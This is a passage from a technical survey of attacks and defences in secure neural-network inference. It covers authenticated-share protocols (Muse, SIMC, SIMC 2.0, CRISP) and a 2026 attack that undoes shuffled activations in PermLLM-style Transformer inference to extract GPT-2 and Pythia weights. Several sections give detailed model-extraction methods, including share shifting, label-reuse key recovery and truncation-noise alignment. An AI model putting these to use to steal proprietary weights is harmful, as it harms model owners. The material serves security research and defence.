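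The first change requires knowing the slope, which is usually a public constant. In PReLU the slope is a trained parameter, but the client can find it by searching for the second shift that preserves the tie. Such activation functions offer little protection even against black-box attacks. In *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025), Chen, Dong and colleagues extracted PReLU networks from raw outputs and from the highest few probabilities. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions* (2026), Qi, Lei and colleagues extended this to labels and to leaky ReLU.

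For swish, Chen and Fan propose shifting the input into the range where the function is nearly linear. This isn't enough on its own, because SEEK finds a value by locating the corner of the ReLU, and swish has no corner. As the client lowers the input, the output departs from a straight line so gradually that the apparent boundary depends on the sensitivity of the test. The boundary appears at an input of about 6.5 if the test can detect a deviation of 0.01, and at about 9.1 if it can detect 0.001.

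A client could get around this by substitution. It first shifts the hidden value far into the linear range, subtracts the shift afterwards, and finds a tie. It then replaces the hidden value with a number of its own and varies that number until the tie returns. The number now equals the hidden value. The replacement is possible because swish is almost exactly zero for very negative inputs. Asselineau and colleagues found that black-box attacks can also exploit the linear ranges of swish and similar functions, and that for several of them the weights are easier to recover, up to scale, than with ReLU.

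Chen and Fan's suggestion about decision trees is more tentative, and they leave the analysis to future work. A decision tree compares features of the input with secret thresholds and follows a branch after each comparison. If a feature is 5 and the threshold is 7, a client that adds to its share in that one comparison sees no change until it has added 2, which reveals the threshold. This would work only if the protocol takes a separate share from the client at each comparison and the two branches lead to different answers. The gain would also be smaller than for a neural network, because the client already chooses the features being compared, and because Tramèr and colleagues had already extracted decision trees through ordinary queries in 2016, though they used confidence scores.

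A network that runs entirely inside a garbled circuit gives a remote client no intermediate shares to shift, and Chen and Fan name this design as one way to prevent their attack. It does not protect a network running on a device the client holds, which is the setting Hashemi, Mehta and colleagues studied in *FaultyGarble*. They used a laser to turn an AND instruction in the processor into an XOR. With an input of 0, the AND would erase the weight, but the XOR passes it on. A second fault makes the ReLUs let negative numbers through, and the client then recovers the layers from last to first, as in the Muse attack.

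## Defences that authenticate the client's shares (2021–2026)

The Muse and SEEK attacks work because the server accepts whatever shares the client supplies. The main defence attaches a tag to every hidden value, and a client that changes the value cannot update the tag without the server's secret key. Muse, the protocol published with the 2021 attack, introduced this defence for hybrid protocols. Three later protocols, SIMC, SIMC 2.0 and CRISP, made it more efficient. None of the four prevents black-box extraction, because the client still receives the network's outputs.

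### How a tag exposes a shift

The server draws a random number α as its key. For each hidden value x, the parties hold shares of x and of its tag, αx. Together these make up an authenticated share.

In the toy network, the hidden value x = 5 is shared modulo 101, with 66 as the client's share and 40 as the server's. If α is 7, the tag is 7·5 = 35, which the parties might share as 15 and 20. If the client adds 10 to its share of x, the hidden value becomes 15, whose correct tag is 7·15 = 105, or 4 modulo 101, but the tag shares still add up to 35. To hide the change, the client would have to add 7·10 = 70 to its tag share, but it doesn't know α.

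The client can only guess, and its guess is right with probability 1/101, because multiplying the 101 possible keys by 10 modulo 101 gives 101 different results. The same holds for every nonzero shift. SIMC and SIMC 2.0 use a 44-bit prime instead of 101. This prime is larger than 2⁴³, so the client's chance is below 2⁻⁴³, or about one in 9 trillion.

### One layer through Muse

Muse extends Delphi, which does most of its cryptography before the client has an input. The toy network's first row, (2, −1) with a bias of 4, illustrates how Muse differs from Delphi.

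1. As in the MiniONN example, the client draws the random pair (10, 7), and a homomorphic step gives it 64 and the server 50. In Muse, this step also tags the client's numbers. With α = 7, the tag on 64 is 44, which the parties might share as 14 and 30.
2. The server garbles a circuit for the ReLU. In Delphi, the client would now collect the labels for 64 by oblivious transfer, and it could ask for the labels for 74 instead. Muse replaces this step with conditional disclosure of secrets, which gives the client the labels only if its number matches the tag.
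3. When the input (3, 5) arrives, the client sends the differences −7 and −2. The server computes its share, 42, and sends the labels for it.
4. The client evaluates the circuit, which adds 42 and 64, gets 5 and leaves it unchanged. The circuit then subtracts the random number that the client prepared for the next layer, say 20, and outputs 86, which represents −15. The client returns the output labels, and the server reads the 86 from them.

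The client cannot shift the value before the ReLU, because it has labels only for 64. It cannot shift the value after the ReLU either, because the 20 also has a tag and the client knows only one label for each output wire. If it sends other differences in step 3, it only chooses another input, which it is allowed to do.

A simplified version of conditional disclosure shows how the labels can depend on the tag. The client submits the bits of its number, and the parties compute the difference between that number and the authenticated one without revealing either. The client then receives each of the server's labels with a random multiple of this difference added. If the client submits 64, the authenticated number, the difference is 0 and the labels are correct. If it submits 74, the difference is 10, and the random multiples of 10 make the labels useless. The parties must also verify that every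 submitted bit is 0 or 1.

This requires multiplying hidden numbers, which the parties do using Beaver triples. Each triple consists of hidden random numbers A, B and C with C = AB, which the parties prepare in advance. Lehmkuhl and colleagues also sped up triple generation by a factor of 8 to 12.5.

### What Muse costs

Once the input arrives, Muse is 1.7 to 2.2 times slower than an equivalent protocol with semi-honest security and uses 1.4 times as much communication. The overhead is larger during preparation. On the MiniONN network for CIFAR-10, Lehmkuhl and colleagues measured about 2.2 times Delphi's preparation time and 20 times its communication.

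Xu and colleagues say that Muse requires at least 15 times as much computation and at least 15 times as much communication as Delphi. The measurements support a factor that large only for communication.

Muse was 13.4 to 21 times faster than earlier protocols that were secure against malicious clients, and it used 2 to 3.6 times less communication. The slides compare it with Overdrive, a general-purpose protocol from 2018 that also protects against a malicious server. Muse's preparation phase was about 21 times faster than Overdrive's, and its answering phase was about 8.6 times faster. Part of the gain comes from a weaker guarantee, since Muse assumes that the server follows the protocol.

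Almost 99% of Muse's communication comes from the non-linear layers, according to Xu and colleagues. By their formula, authenticating a single ReLU takes more than 185 KB for a 44-bit prime, excluding the garbled circuit itself. The CIFAR-10 network has roughly 175,000 ReLUs, so one query would require more than 30 gigabytes of communication.

### SIMC: circuit labels as one-time pads

*SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) reduced the work needed to get from the garbled circuit to authenticated shares. After the ReLU, the parties need shares of the result and of its tag. Computing the tag inside the garbled circuit would take many gates because it requires multiplying by α. SIMC's circuit instead outputs only the bits of the hidden value and of its ReLU, and the parties build the tags from the circuit's labels.

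Suppose the hidden value is 5, or 101 in binary, and α is again 7. The server draws a random number for each bit, say 30, 12 and 50 from lowest to highest. It encrypts 30 with the label for 0 on the lowest bit's wire, and 30 + 7 with the label for 1. It does the same for the other bits. Each label serves as a one-time pad, a random key that encrypts a single message.

The client has one label per wire, so it can open one message from each pair. It gets 37, 12 and 57, but cannot tell whether these include the 7. It then weights them by the value of each bit:

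37 + 2·12 + 4·57 = 289, or 87 modulo 101

The server takes the negative of its own weighted sum:

−(30 + 2·12 + 4·50) = −254, or 49 modulo 101

The two results add up to 35, the tag on 5. The higher bits are all 0 and cancel out. The parties get shares of the ReLU's output and its tag in the same way, with no multiplication inside the circuit.

SIMC lets the client enter any share into the circuit and checks it later by comparing two tags, which must be equal. The first comes from the linear layer, where the server multiplies both x and αx by the weights and so produces a tag on the output. The second comes from the circuit. If the client enters 76 instead of 66, the circuit works with 15 and the labels give a tag of 4, while the linear layer's tag is still 35, so the check fails.

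Another check detects shifts made after the ReLU. The client sends the server encryptions of its shares of the result t and the tag d. The server then computes α³t − α²d, which is zero if d = αt. The client must also prove that its ciphertexts are valid, without revealing their contents.

At the end, the server multiplies each difference by a random number and adds up the results. It sends its share of the logits only if the total is zero. A cheating client can pass this check if the random multipliers cancel the differences, which has probability 1/p for a prime p. Otherwise, the total is a polynomial in α of degree at most three, which is zero for at most three keys. The client's chance of passing is therefore at most 4/p, or less than one in 2 trillion for a 44-bit prime. SEEK used about half a billion queries on ResNet-18. If a client shifted its shares in all of them, the chance that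 any would pass is about one in 4,000.

This check also blocks SEEK's safe errors. Any shift makes the tags invalid, so the server withholds the output even if the label would not have changed.

### Did SIMC reach semi-honest cost?

SIMC used 23 to 29 times less communication than Muse and was up to 11.4 times faster on the same benchmarks. For ReLU and similar functions alone, it used more than 28 times less communication and was up to 43 times faster. Chandran and colleagues write that SIMC even beats the state-of-the-art semi-honest system. They also built SIMC++, which does most of the work before the input arrives and leaves the same amount as Muse for afterwards.

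SIMC matches the "semi-honest cost" in its title when compared with an ordinary garbled circuit, but not when compared with CrypTFlow2. Xu and colleagues report that SIMC uses 11.92 KB per ReLU, or about 2,200 bits of communication for each bit of the modulus. Rathee and colleagues' figure for an ordinary garbled circuit with a prime modulus works out at about 2,300, so authentication adds almost no communication by this measure. CrypTFlow2, which replaces the circuit with oblivious transfer, needs only about 165. Extending such a protocol to malicious clients is harder, because nearly every step of its comparison would need tags.

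The benchmarks are small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. According to SIMC's *Artifact Appendix*, the totals come from running each type of layer separately and adding up the results. A disclaimer in the public code for *SIMC* describes it as a proof-of-concept prototype. Muse's end-to-end experiments are on a separate branch of its public code, which Lehmkuhl and colleagues had not merged because of bugs.

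### SIMC 2.0: only the sign test in the circuit

SIMC 2.0, by Xu and colleagues, moves more work out of the circuit. ReLU(x) equals x times s, where s is 1 if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The circuit outputs the bits of x and the single number s, and the parties multiply x by s outside the circuit with a Beaver triple.

Suppose that x is 5 and s is 1, and the triple is A = 30, B = 8 and C = 38, since 30·8 is 38 modulo 101. The parties reveal x − A = −25 and s − B = −7, which disclose nothing because A and B are random. They then compute

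C + (x − A)B + (s − B)A + (x − A)(s − B) = 38 − 200 − 210 + 175 = −197

which is 5 modulo 101. They carry out this calculation on shares, and do the same with the tags.

The server must also check the numbers the parties reveal. Suppose x is −5 and s is 0, and the client misreports its share so that s − B appears to be −7 instead of −8. The formula then gives −5 instead of 0, and the tag calculation gives a tag that matches, so the ReLU would let a negative number through, as in the Muse attack. The tags on s and B can catch this, but the final check that Xu and colleagues write out has no term for it, so an implementation must test the revealed numbers separately.

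Xu and colleagues' gate counts show that SIMC 2.0 shrinks the circuit by about one third, from 249 gates in SIMC to 161, although they describe the reduction as about two thirds. Communication falls by less, from 11.92 to 9.21 KB per ReLU, because the encrypted messages for the tags remain.

The larger gain in speed comes from the linear layers. A packed ciphertext holds many numbers, and the server can add two of them only after a rotation that brings them into the same position. Rotations are much slower than homomorphic additions. In SIMC 2.0, the server avoids many rotations by leaving sums unfinished, masking the separate terms and sending them to the client. Each party then adds up its own shares without encryption. This and a better arrangement of the weights cut the rotations for ResNet-50 from about 2 million to 51,000. Individual linear layers run up to 17.4 times faster.

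The table shows Xu and colleagues' measurements for complete networks trained on CIFAR-10. The slower connection linked a local computer to an Amazon server.

| Network | Protocol | Time, local network | Time, slower connection | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | SIMC | 72.4 s | 97.6 s | 5.81 GB |
| VGG-16 | SIMC 2.0 | 34.5 s | 54.2 s | 4.13 GB |
| ResNet-18 | SIMC | 77.1 s | 118.3 s | 4.27 GB |
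| ResNet-18 | SIMC 2.0 | 35.0 s | 65.6 s | 3.04 GB |
| ResNet-50 | SIMC | 434.8 s | 683.9 s | 29.50 GB |
| ResNet-50 | SIMC 2.0 | 111.3 s | 296.4 s | 21.00 GB |
| ResNet-101 | SIMC | 802.3 s | 1,195.2 s | 46.13 GB |
| ResNet-101 | SIMC 2.0 | 186.5 s | 478.1 s | 31.85 GB |

Yu and colleagues' 2026 semi-honest system is about ten times faster on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, but it ran on different hardware and followed several more years of work on the linear layers.

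### CRISP: no garbled circuit

*CRISP* (Fang, Zheng and Gu, 2026) replaces the garbled circuit with function secret sharing, which splits a function into two keys, one for each party. Both parties apply their keys to the same public number, and the results are shares of the function's value. Neither key alone reveals the function.

If the hidden value x is 5, the parties might use a random mask r of 30, which neither knows. They exchange one masked share each, and both learn the masked value x + r = 35. Their keys encode a function that subtracts 30 from any number above 30 and returns 0 otherwise, so they get shares of 5. If x is −5, the masked value is 25 and they get shares of 0. A second pair of keys encodes the same function multiplied by α, which gives the tag. The parties evaluate it on the same masked value, so the tag requires no further communication.

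With 32-bit numbers, each ReLU therefore takes 64 bits of communication in a single exchange. The comparison occasionally fails because the public number wraps around. For example, if the activation is 5 and r is 98, their sum is 2 modulo 101, which is below 98, so the ReLU wrongly returns 0. The chance of this error is the size of the activation divided by the modulus, and it is small for 32-bit numbers.

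CRISP also avoids the second multiplication in each linear layer. Its homomorphic scheme, CKKS, encrypts complex numbers, but ordinary networks use only the real part, so CRISP puts the tag in the imaginary part. With α = 7, the value 5 becomes 5 + 35i. Multiplying this by a weight of 2 gives 10 + 70i, and 70 is the correct tag on 10.

Fang and colleagues compared CRISP with SIMC on the two standard benchmarks. These figures exclude the preparatory phase.

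| Benchmark | Protocol | Traffic, linear layers | Traffic, non-linear layers | Time, linear layers | Time, non-linear layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SIMC | 48 MB | 126 MB | 6.73 s | 1.53 s |
| MNIST | CRISP | 49 MB | 0.11 MB | 4.57 s | 0.09 s |
| CIFAR-10 | SIMC | 135 MB | 2,109 MB | 32.37 s | 2.14 s |
| CIFAR-10 | CRISP | 135 MB | 1.36 MB | 20.86 s | 1.58 s |

CRISP reduces communication by 94% on CIFAR-10 and 72% on MNIST, and latency by 35% on CIFAR-10 and 43% on MNIST. The abstract's figures of "up to 94%" and "up to 43%" therefore come from different benchmarks. On CIFAR-10, almost all the time saved comes from the linear layers, because a local network can transfer 2 gigabytes quickly. CRISP's advantage should be larger on a slower connection. Accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points on both neural networks.

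Fang and colleagues also write that 262,144 ReLUs take about 2 KB in CRISP and at least 218 MB in SIMC. At their own figure of 64 bits per ReLU, the CRISP total would be 2 MB, and at Xu and colleagues' figure of 11.92 KB per ReLU, the SIMC total would be about 3 GB.

### What CRISP's figures leave out

Neither the server nor the client can safely generate the keys for function secret sharing alone. Either one would then know r and could read the client's activations from x + r, and the client could use them to solve for the weights. Fang and colleagues suggest a trusted third party, a semi-trusted dealer, or a two-party protocol with malicious security. They report 78 MB of preparatory traffic for the CIFAR-10 network, compared with 4,063 MB for SIMC. That is less than 500 bytes per ReLU, so the figure probably covers delivering the keys but not generating them securely between two parties.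 If CRISP depends on a dealer, many services could not obtain its advantage over SIMC in practice.

The tags also offer less protection in a ring than in a field. Modulo 16, for example, a shift of 8 changes the tag by 8α, which is 0 if α is even and 8 if it is odd, so the client has a 50% chance of guessing the correction. The client has the same chance with a shift of half the modulus in CRISP's 32-bit ring, which flips the sign of the hidden value.

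Fang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose a known solution, computing with extra bits. With 40 extra bits, the chance of escaping detection falls to 2⁻⁴⁰. But they say that all their computations use a 32-bit ring, so their measurements do not appear to include the extra bits. Using 72-bit numbers would raise the traffic per ReLU from 64 to 144 bits, still far below SIMC's, and would slow down the linear layers.

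CKKS adds another complication because its results are approximate, while CRISP's final check requires a total of exactly zero. The protocol as written has no tolerance or rounding step. Rounding every result to the nearest whole number would fix this if the errors stayed below one half.

### Does SIMC leak activations?

Fang and colleagues argue that SIMC can reveal activations when a developer adds certain garbled-circuit optimizations. Their argument concerns the first bit of each label. SIMC's server sends two encrypted messages per output wire, and the first bit of the client's label indicates which one the client can open. The server assigns these bits at random for each wire, so the client cannot tell from the bit whether the wire carries a 0 or a 1.

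This protection lasts for only one evaluation. Reusable garbled circuits, which cryptographers proposed in 2013, let a client evaluate one circuit on many inputs. If SIMC used one with the same labels each time, the client could compare the first bits across queries. For example, if the labels for 0 on three output wires began with 1, 0 and 1, the client would see 101 whenever the ReLU returned 0 and 000 whenever it returned 5. Because ReLUs often return 0, the client could identify the pattern for 0 and decode the others. Positive values pass through the ReLU unchanged, so the client could also use them to decode the bits of the input.

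The client would then know the inputs and outputs of the linear layers and could recover the weights by least squares, as it could in the systems that revealed activations. Fang and colleagues tested the least-squares step on the fully connected layer of the CIFAR-10 network. The mean squared error of the recovered weights and biases stayed below 0.0001.

That bound allows a typical error of 0.01 per weight, which is much less precise than SEEK's result on ResNet-18. More importantly, the experiment shows that an attacker who knows the activations can recover the weights, which was already clear in 2020, but not that SIMC reveals the activations.

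The argument is sound for the modified protocol, but reusing the labels would also expose the key α, because SIMC uses them as one-time pads. A client that had seen both labels for a wire could decrypt both messages in the next query and subtract them to get α. If the messages were 30 and 37, for example, α would be 7. The client could then forge the tag for any later shift in that query and carry out the Muse attack.

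SIMC itself garbles a new circuit for every ReLU in every query, and its security proof covers only this version, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. Reusable circuits are an unlikely optimization because the known constructions need much heavier cryptography than ordinary garbling. Fang and colleagues name two other techniques that remove the bit the client needs to choose a message. These would stop SIMC from working correctly but would not make it leak. The optimizations Xu and colleagues use in SIMC 2.0, including free-XOR and half-gates, keep that bit and do not reuse labels.

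### Authentication for Transformers

Muse supports convolutional networks with ReLUs, and the published tests of SIMC, SIMC 2.0 and CRISP also use small image classifiers or ResNet-type networks. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain functions such as softmax and GELU, which are harder to compute securely than a ReLU. Fang and colleagues leave more complex models to future work.

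Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) built Mosformer, which runs Transformers with malicious security and, like CRISP, uses function secret sharing. On full-size BERT and GPT-2 models, its online phase was at least as fast as those of leading semi-honest systems, including BOLT and BumbleBee. Mosformer protects against more than a malicious client, but it divides the computation among three parties, so it is not a direct replacement for a hybrid protocol.

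## Shuffled activations in Transformer inference and how they were undone (2022–2026)

Transformers gave designers a new reason to show activations to the client, as GELU-Net and BAYHENN had done before 2020. Under encryption, a linear layer usually takes two rounds of messages, but a non-linear layer takes dozens. Li and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which the non-linear layers accounted for 75% to 90% of the total time. Several systems therefore shuffle the activations into a random order and compute the non-linear functions on them unencrypted. Their designers argued that nobody could guess the order, but in 2026 Li and colleagues showed that a client can follow the protocol and still recover weights, without guessing the order, by matching up the numbers from different queries.

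### What a Transformer computes

A Transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (768 numbers in GPT-2). A stack of similar blocks then updates the vectors, and the model uses the last vector to score every token that could come next.

Each block has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. A linear layer computes three vectors for each token, called Q, K and V. The model multiplies the current token's Q by the K of every token so far, which gives one score per token. Softmax turns the scores into positive fractions that add up to 1, and the model uses them as weights to average the V vectors. Another linear layer processes the average.

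The feed-forward part has two linear layers with GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, between them. The first layer makes the vector four times as long, and the second restores its original length. Both parts of the block also use layer normalization, which shifts and rescales a vector so that its numbers have a standard mean and spread.

A ReLU takes one secure comparison, but softmax needs exponentials and a division, and layer normalization needs the reciprocal of a square root. Protocols approximate these functions with polynomials or repeated steps, and each step requires more messages. *CENTAUR* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) ran the Transformer BERT-base with general-purpose secure-computation software, and communication took 865 of the 881 seconds.

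### The shuffling defence

GELU and ReLU act on each number separately, so the order of the numbers does not matter. With ReLU, for example, if the activations are (5, −5, 3), the client might see (3, 5, −5). It returns (3, 5, 0), and the server restores the order to get (5, 0, 3). Softmax and layer normalization combine all the numbers in a vector, but the sums they use are the same in any order, so shuffling within a vector works for them too.

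A vector of d numbers has d! possible orders, so a random guess is right with probability 1/d!. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders for 20 numbers and more than 2⁴³²⁵⁰ for 4,096.

The defence also needs a fresh order for every query. If the order stayed the same, the client could apply least squares to the shuffled vectors, as in the attacks on the earlier systems, and recover the weights, except for their order. With fresh orders, numbers in the same position in different vectors usually belong to different neurons, so the client cannot combine the equations from different queries.

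Zheng, Chen and colleagues called this technique "compute-after-permutation" in *Towards Secure and Practical Machine Learning via Secret Sharing and Random Permutation* (2021; published in a journal in 2022). In their system, two servers hold shares of the data, and a third computes the non-linear functions on a shuffled batch. Zheng and colleagues reported that the system was up to five times as fast as leading cryptographic methods, with up to 80% less traffic.

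They knew that Wong and colleagues had broken GELU-Net and BAYHENN, but called their own method "practically secure" based on the number of possible orders and a statistical measure of how much the shuffled values reveal about the original data. Neither accounts for what someone could learn about the weights by combining many queries.

### PermLLM and Centaur

*PermLLM* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the shuffled activations to the client. A third party prepares random numbers in advance, but only the client and server take part in the query.

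Suppose the hidden activations are (5, −5), the client's share is (3, −6), the server's share is (2, 1), and the server's secret order swaps the two numbers. The shuffle then works as follows.

1. In advance, the helper gives the client two random vectors, (10, 20) and (7, 4). It swaps the numbers in (10, 20), subtracts (7, 4) and gives the server the result, (13, 6).
2. The client subtracts (10, 20) from its share and sends (−7, −26).
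3. The server adds its own share, which gives (−5, −25). It swaps the numbers, adds (13, 6) and sends the client (−12, 1).
4. The client adds (7, 4) and gets (−5, 5).

The client now has the activations in shuffled order but does not know the permutation, and the server has learned nothing about the activations. The client computes the non-linear function, and a second shuffle returns the results to their original positions as secret shares.

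PermLLM needs three rounds of messages to compute any function that acts on each number separately. For GELU on 100,000 numbers, it sends 1.15 megabytes, while the earlier system Puma sends about 170 megabytes in about 200 rounds. PermLLM ran ChatGLM-6B, a language model with 6 billion parameters, at about 3 seconds per token over a fast connection. According to Zheng and colleagues, earlier cryptographic systems needed at least several minutes and gigabytes of traffic per token.

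PermLLM also shuffles the scores for the next token before the client sees them. The scores are a linear function of the last hidden vector, so a client that collected enough unshuffled scores would learn about the model's final layer. The client picks a position in the shuffled list and uses a private lookup to find the corresponding token. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the security of the shuffle rests on a non-standard assumption.

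Luo and colleagues built Centaur, in which a model developer and a cloud platform carry out the computation and the platform sees the shuffled activations. The client supplies shares of its input and receives the result. Centaur was 5.0 to 30.4 times faster than other secure Transformer systems. Luo and colleagues state that random permutation cannot directly provide theoretical security, and they rely on experiments instead. They used three methods to try to reconstruct the input text from what the platform sees. The average overlap with the original text was between 38% and 91% without shuffling. With shuffling, it was between 0.4% and 6.4%, about the same as for random data.

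Later attacks contradicted this evidence even for the inputs. *Hidden No More* introduced one that reconstructs prompts almost perfectly from shuffled activations, and Kim and Lee report that an attack of this kind recovers input tokens in both PermLLM and Centaur.

In Centaur, the platform also holds the model's weights, shuffled into an order that the developer fixes during setup. Li and colleagues' attack recovers weights in an unknown order, so it would give the platform little new information. A client in Centaur cannot carry out the attack because it sees no intermediate activations. PermLLM is therefore the more relevant target for model extraction by a client.

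### Small errors that make runs comparable

Chen and Fan remarked in 2022 that shuffling would increase a SEEK attacker's work by only a constant factor, but that attacker deviates from the protocol. Li and colleagues assume a client that follows the protocol, chooses its prompts freely, and sees the activations around each linear layer, which are freshly shuffled for every query.

The client can undo the shuffling if two vectors contain nearly the same numbers. To get such vectors from an image classifier, it could change one pixel slightly. A language model accepts only whole tokens, and replacing a token usually changes the activations too much. Li and colleagues' client therefore submits the same prompt thousands of times and relies on small random errors in the secure arithmetic.

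These errors come from truncation, the division that follows a fixed-point multiplication. The parties divide their shares separately and round down, so the result depends on how the protocol happened to split the hidden product. For example, suppose the scale is 16 and the product is 100, so the correct result, rounded down, is 6. Shares of 68 and 32 give 4 and 2, which add up to 6, but shares of 37 and 63 give 2 and 3, which add up to 5.

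*The Communication-Friendly Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning against Malicious Adversaries* (2024) attributes this one-bit error to the carry from the discarded digits. Designers usually accept it because it barely affects the model's predictions. According to *High Performance Logistic Regression for Privacy-Preserving Genome Analysis* (2020), the error almost always flips at most the last bit. The same paper raises concerns about a much rarer error, which replaces the result with a random number.

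With 18 bits after the binary point, a common default, one unit in the last place is 2⁻¹⁸, or about 0.000004. The shares are random, so the errors differ each time the client submits the prompt. Later layers pass on these differences and add their own. The client thus obtains the thousands of slightly different activation vectors it needs.

### Aligning two vectors by hand

Suppose that a layer has four activations. In one run they are (0.52, −1.30, 0.47, 2.10), and in the next they are (0.53, −1.31, 0.46, 2.11). The differences are much larger than real truncation errors so that they are easier to see. The client sees both vectors in shuffled order:

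- Run A: (2.10, 0.47, −1.30, 0.52)
- Run B: (0.46, 2.11, 0.53, −1.31)

It calculates the squared difference between every number in A and every number in B.

| | B: 0.46 | B: 2.11 | B: 0.53 | B: −1.31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2.10 | 2.6896 | **0.0001** | 2.4649 | 11.6281 |
| A: 0.47 | **0.0001** | 2.6896 | 0.0036 | 3.1684 |
| A: −1.30 | 3.0976 | 11.6281 | 3.3489 | **0.0001** |
| A: 0.52 | 0.0036 | 2.5281 | **0.0001** | 3.3489 |

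The client then looks for the one-to-one matching with the smallest total. Li and colleagues use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for such assignment problems. Here the smallest total is 0.0004, from the entries in bold. Swapping the matches for 0.47 and 0.52 would raise it to 0.0074. The client rearranges run B as (2.11, 0.46, −1.31, 0.53), which puts both runs in the same order, but it still does not know the original order.

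Because each item is a single number and the cost is a squared difference, sorting both vectors and matching them by rank finds the lowest-cost matching. The client can therefore align even very long vectors quickly. The d! possible orders offer no protection because the client does not have to search them.

A mismatch occurs when two activations are so close that the truncation error reverses their ranks. These mismatches do limited damage because the client swaps two numbers that were almost equal.

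### From aligned vectors to weights

The client chooses one run as a reference and reorders the activations from all the other runs to match it, separately at each layer. With the inputs and outputs in consistent orders, the client can solve for the weights by least squares. The recovered weights are correct up to a reordering of the rows and columns of each weight matrix.

The extracted network is functionally equivalent to the original, apart from numerical errors, even though the client does not know the order of the hidden activations. If the reference run for the toy network shows the two hidden activations in swapped order, the client recovers the rows (−4, 1) and (2, −1) for the first layer, with biases 2 and 4, and the rows (1, 3) and (2, 1) for the second layer, with the biases −2 and 6 unchanged. With the input (3, 5), the hidden values are −5 and 5, the ReLU turns them into 0 and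 5, and the logits are 13 and 11, exactly as in the original.

As in the earlier least-squares attacks, the widest layer sets the minimum number of queries, about 3,072 for GPT-2. In practice, an attacker needs more because the vectors are so similar.

Suppose a neuron computes 2x₁ − x₂. The inputs (3, 5) and (3.001, 5) give 1 and 1.002, and dividing the change in the output by the change in the input gives the correct weight, 2. If the second output is too high by 0.0001, the result is 2.1, because dividing by 0.001 multiplies the error by a thousand.

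Such a system is ill-conditioned. The usual measure is the condition number, which compares how much the input vectors vary in their most and least variable directions. Li and colleagues discard directions whose variation is less than a ten-millionth of the largest. Keeping more directions improved the recovered weights up to this threshold, beyond which numerical errors outweighed the gain.

They also use 16 queries for each unit of the model's largest dimension. Pythia-70m, a small language model whose largest dimension is 2,048, therefore needs 32,768 queries. For GPT-2, whose largest dimension is 3,072, the paper gives 49,512, but 16 × 3,072 is 49,152, so two digits appear to be transposed.

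A rough calculation suggests that the extra queries reduce the typical error in a weight to about 0.005, which is within the range that Li and colleagues measured. The calculation assumes that truncation adds an error to each output about as large as the variation in each input, and that the input errors are independent. With about 46,000 more equations than unknowns, the typical error would then be about 1/√46,000.

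### Results on Pythia-70m and GPT-2

Li and colleagues tested the alignment at three levels of fixed-point precision. The table shows the average number of activations they matched correctly before and after the linear layer that lengthens the vector.

| Model | Numbers in the vector | Correct, 14 bits | Correct, 16 bits | Correct, 18 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 512 | 508 | 511 | 512 |
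| Pythia-70m | 2,048 | 1,996 | 2,040 | 2,046 |
| GPT-2 | 768 | 756 | 766 | 766 |
| GPT-2 | 3,072 | 3,052 | 3,066 | 3,070 |

They write that at every precision, fewer than 2% of the elements were mismatched. For Pythia-70m at 14 bits the share was slightly higher, about 2.5%, since 1,996 of 2,048 elements matched. At the default 18 bits, no more than about 0.5% were mismatched in any layer they list.

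After allowing for the reordering, the recovered weights mostly differed from the originals by 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻². Errors were consistently smaller for Pythia-70m than for GPT-2. To see how much the errors mattered, Li and colleagues measured perplexity on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing among when it predicts the next one, so lower is better.

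| Version | Pythia-70m | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.81 | 21.11 |
| Extracted copy | 44.46 | 47.92 |
| Copy after fine-tuning | 32.43 | 21.15 |

Before fine-tuning, the copies were clearly worse than the originals, and the GPT-2 copy had more than twice the original's perplexity. At most six minutes of fine-tuning brought both copies close to the originals. An untrained network would almost certainly not get that far in six minutes, so most of the copies' ability must come from the extracted weights.

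Li and colleagues call the recovery "near-lossless", but their test doesn't support so strong a claim. Similar perplexity on one dataset does not show that a copy gives the same answers as the original, and fine-tuning may improve the copy's predictions while moving its weights away from the original model's.

### Limits of the attack

Both models are small, and Li and colleagues say that accuracy tends to fall as models grow. A larger model has wider layers, so the client must solve for more unknowns from vectors that still differ only slightly. Li and colleagues suggest higher numerical precision or iterative methods as remedies but do not test them.

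Li and colleagues have not shown a complete extraction from PermLLM either. Its parties multiply Q, K and V on secret shares, so the client does not see these vectors, but it does see the input to the attention part and the scores that enter softmax. The scores depend on the product of the weight matrices for Q and K. For vectors of 768 numbers, this product has 768², or 589,824, unknown entries in each attention head (one of several attention calculations that run in parallel). Li and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

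The attack recovered the combined weights for V and the linear layer after attention, with errors below 0.004 for Pythia-70m and below 0.14 for GPT-2. The GPT-2 bound is more than ten times the highest error reported for the other layers. The paper attributes this larger error to GPT-2's 12 attention heads, which make the linear system larger.

PermLLM also uses floating-point numbers instead of the fixed-point arithmetic in Li and colleagues' tests, but this probably does not protect it from the attack. PermLLM hides each value behind random numbers about 100 times as large, and its 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits. Rounding errors should therefore vary between runs by at least several millionths of the value, which is comparable to truncation at 18 bits. Nobody has published a test of the attack on this arithmetic.

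Li and colleagues estimated that the attack costs less than one dollar by multiplying the number of queries by the price of an ordinary commercial language-model service, assuming a short prompt and a one-word answer. At 49,152 queries for a dollar, each query would cost about 0.002 cents. A secure-inference operator would have to charge more, because secure inference uses far more computation and communication.

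Time could be a greater obstacle for large models. ChatGLM-6B's vectors have 4,096 numbers, and if its widest layer is four times as wide, the same rule gives 262,144 queries. At PermLLM's 3 seconds per token, running them one after another would take about nine days, although a client could run some in parallel.

### Would exact truncation or noise stop it?

With exact truncation, every run of the same prompt would produce the same activations. They would be trivial to align, but every run would give the same equation, so the client could not solve for the weights. This would stop the attack as Li and colleagues describe it.

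CrypTFlow2 already truncates exactly, although Li and colleagues list it among the systems with a random one-bit error. Exact truncation requires secure comparisons, and running them after every linear layer would use up some of the time that shuffling saves.

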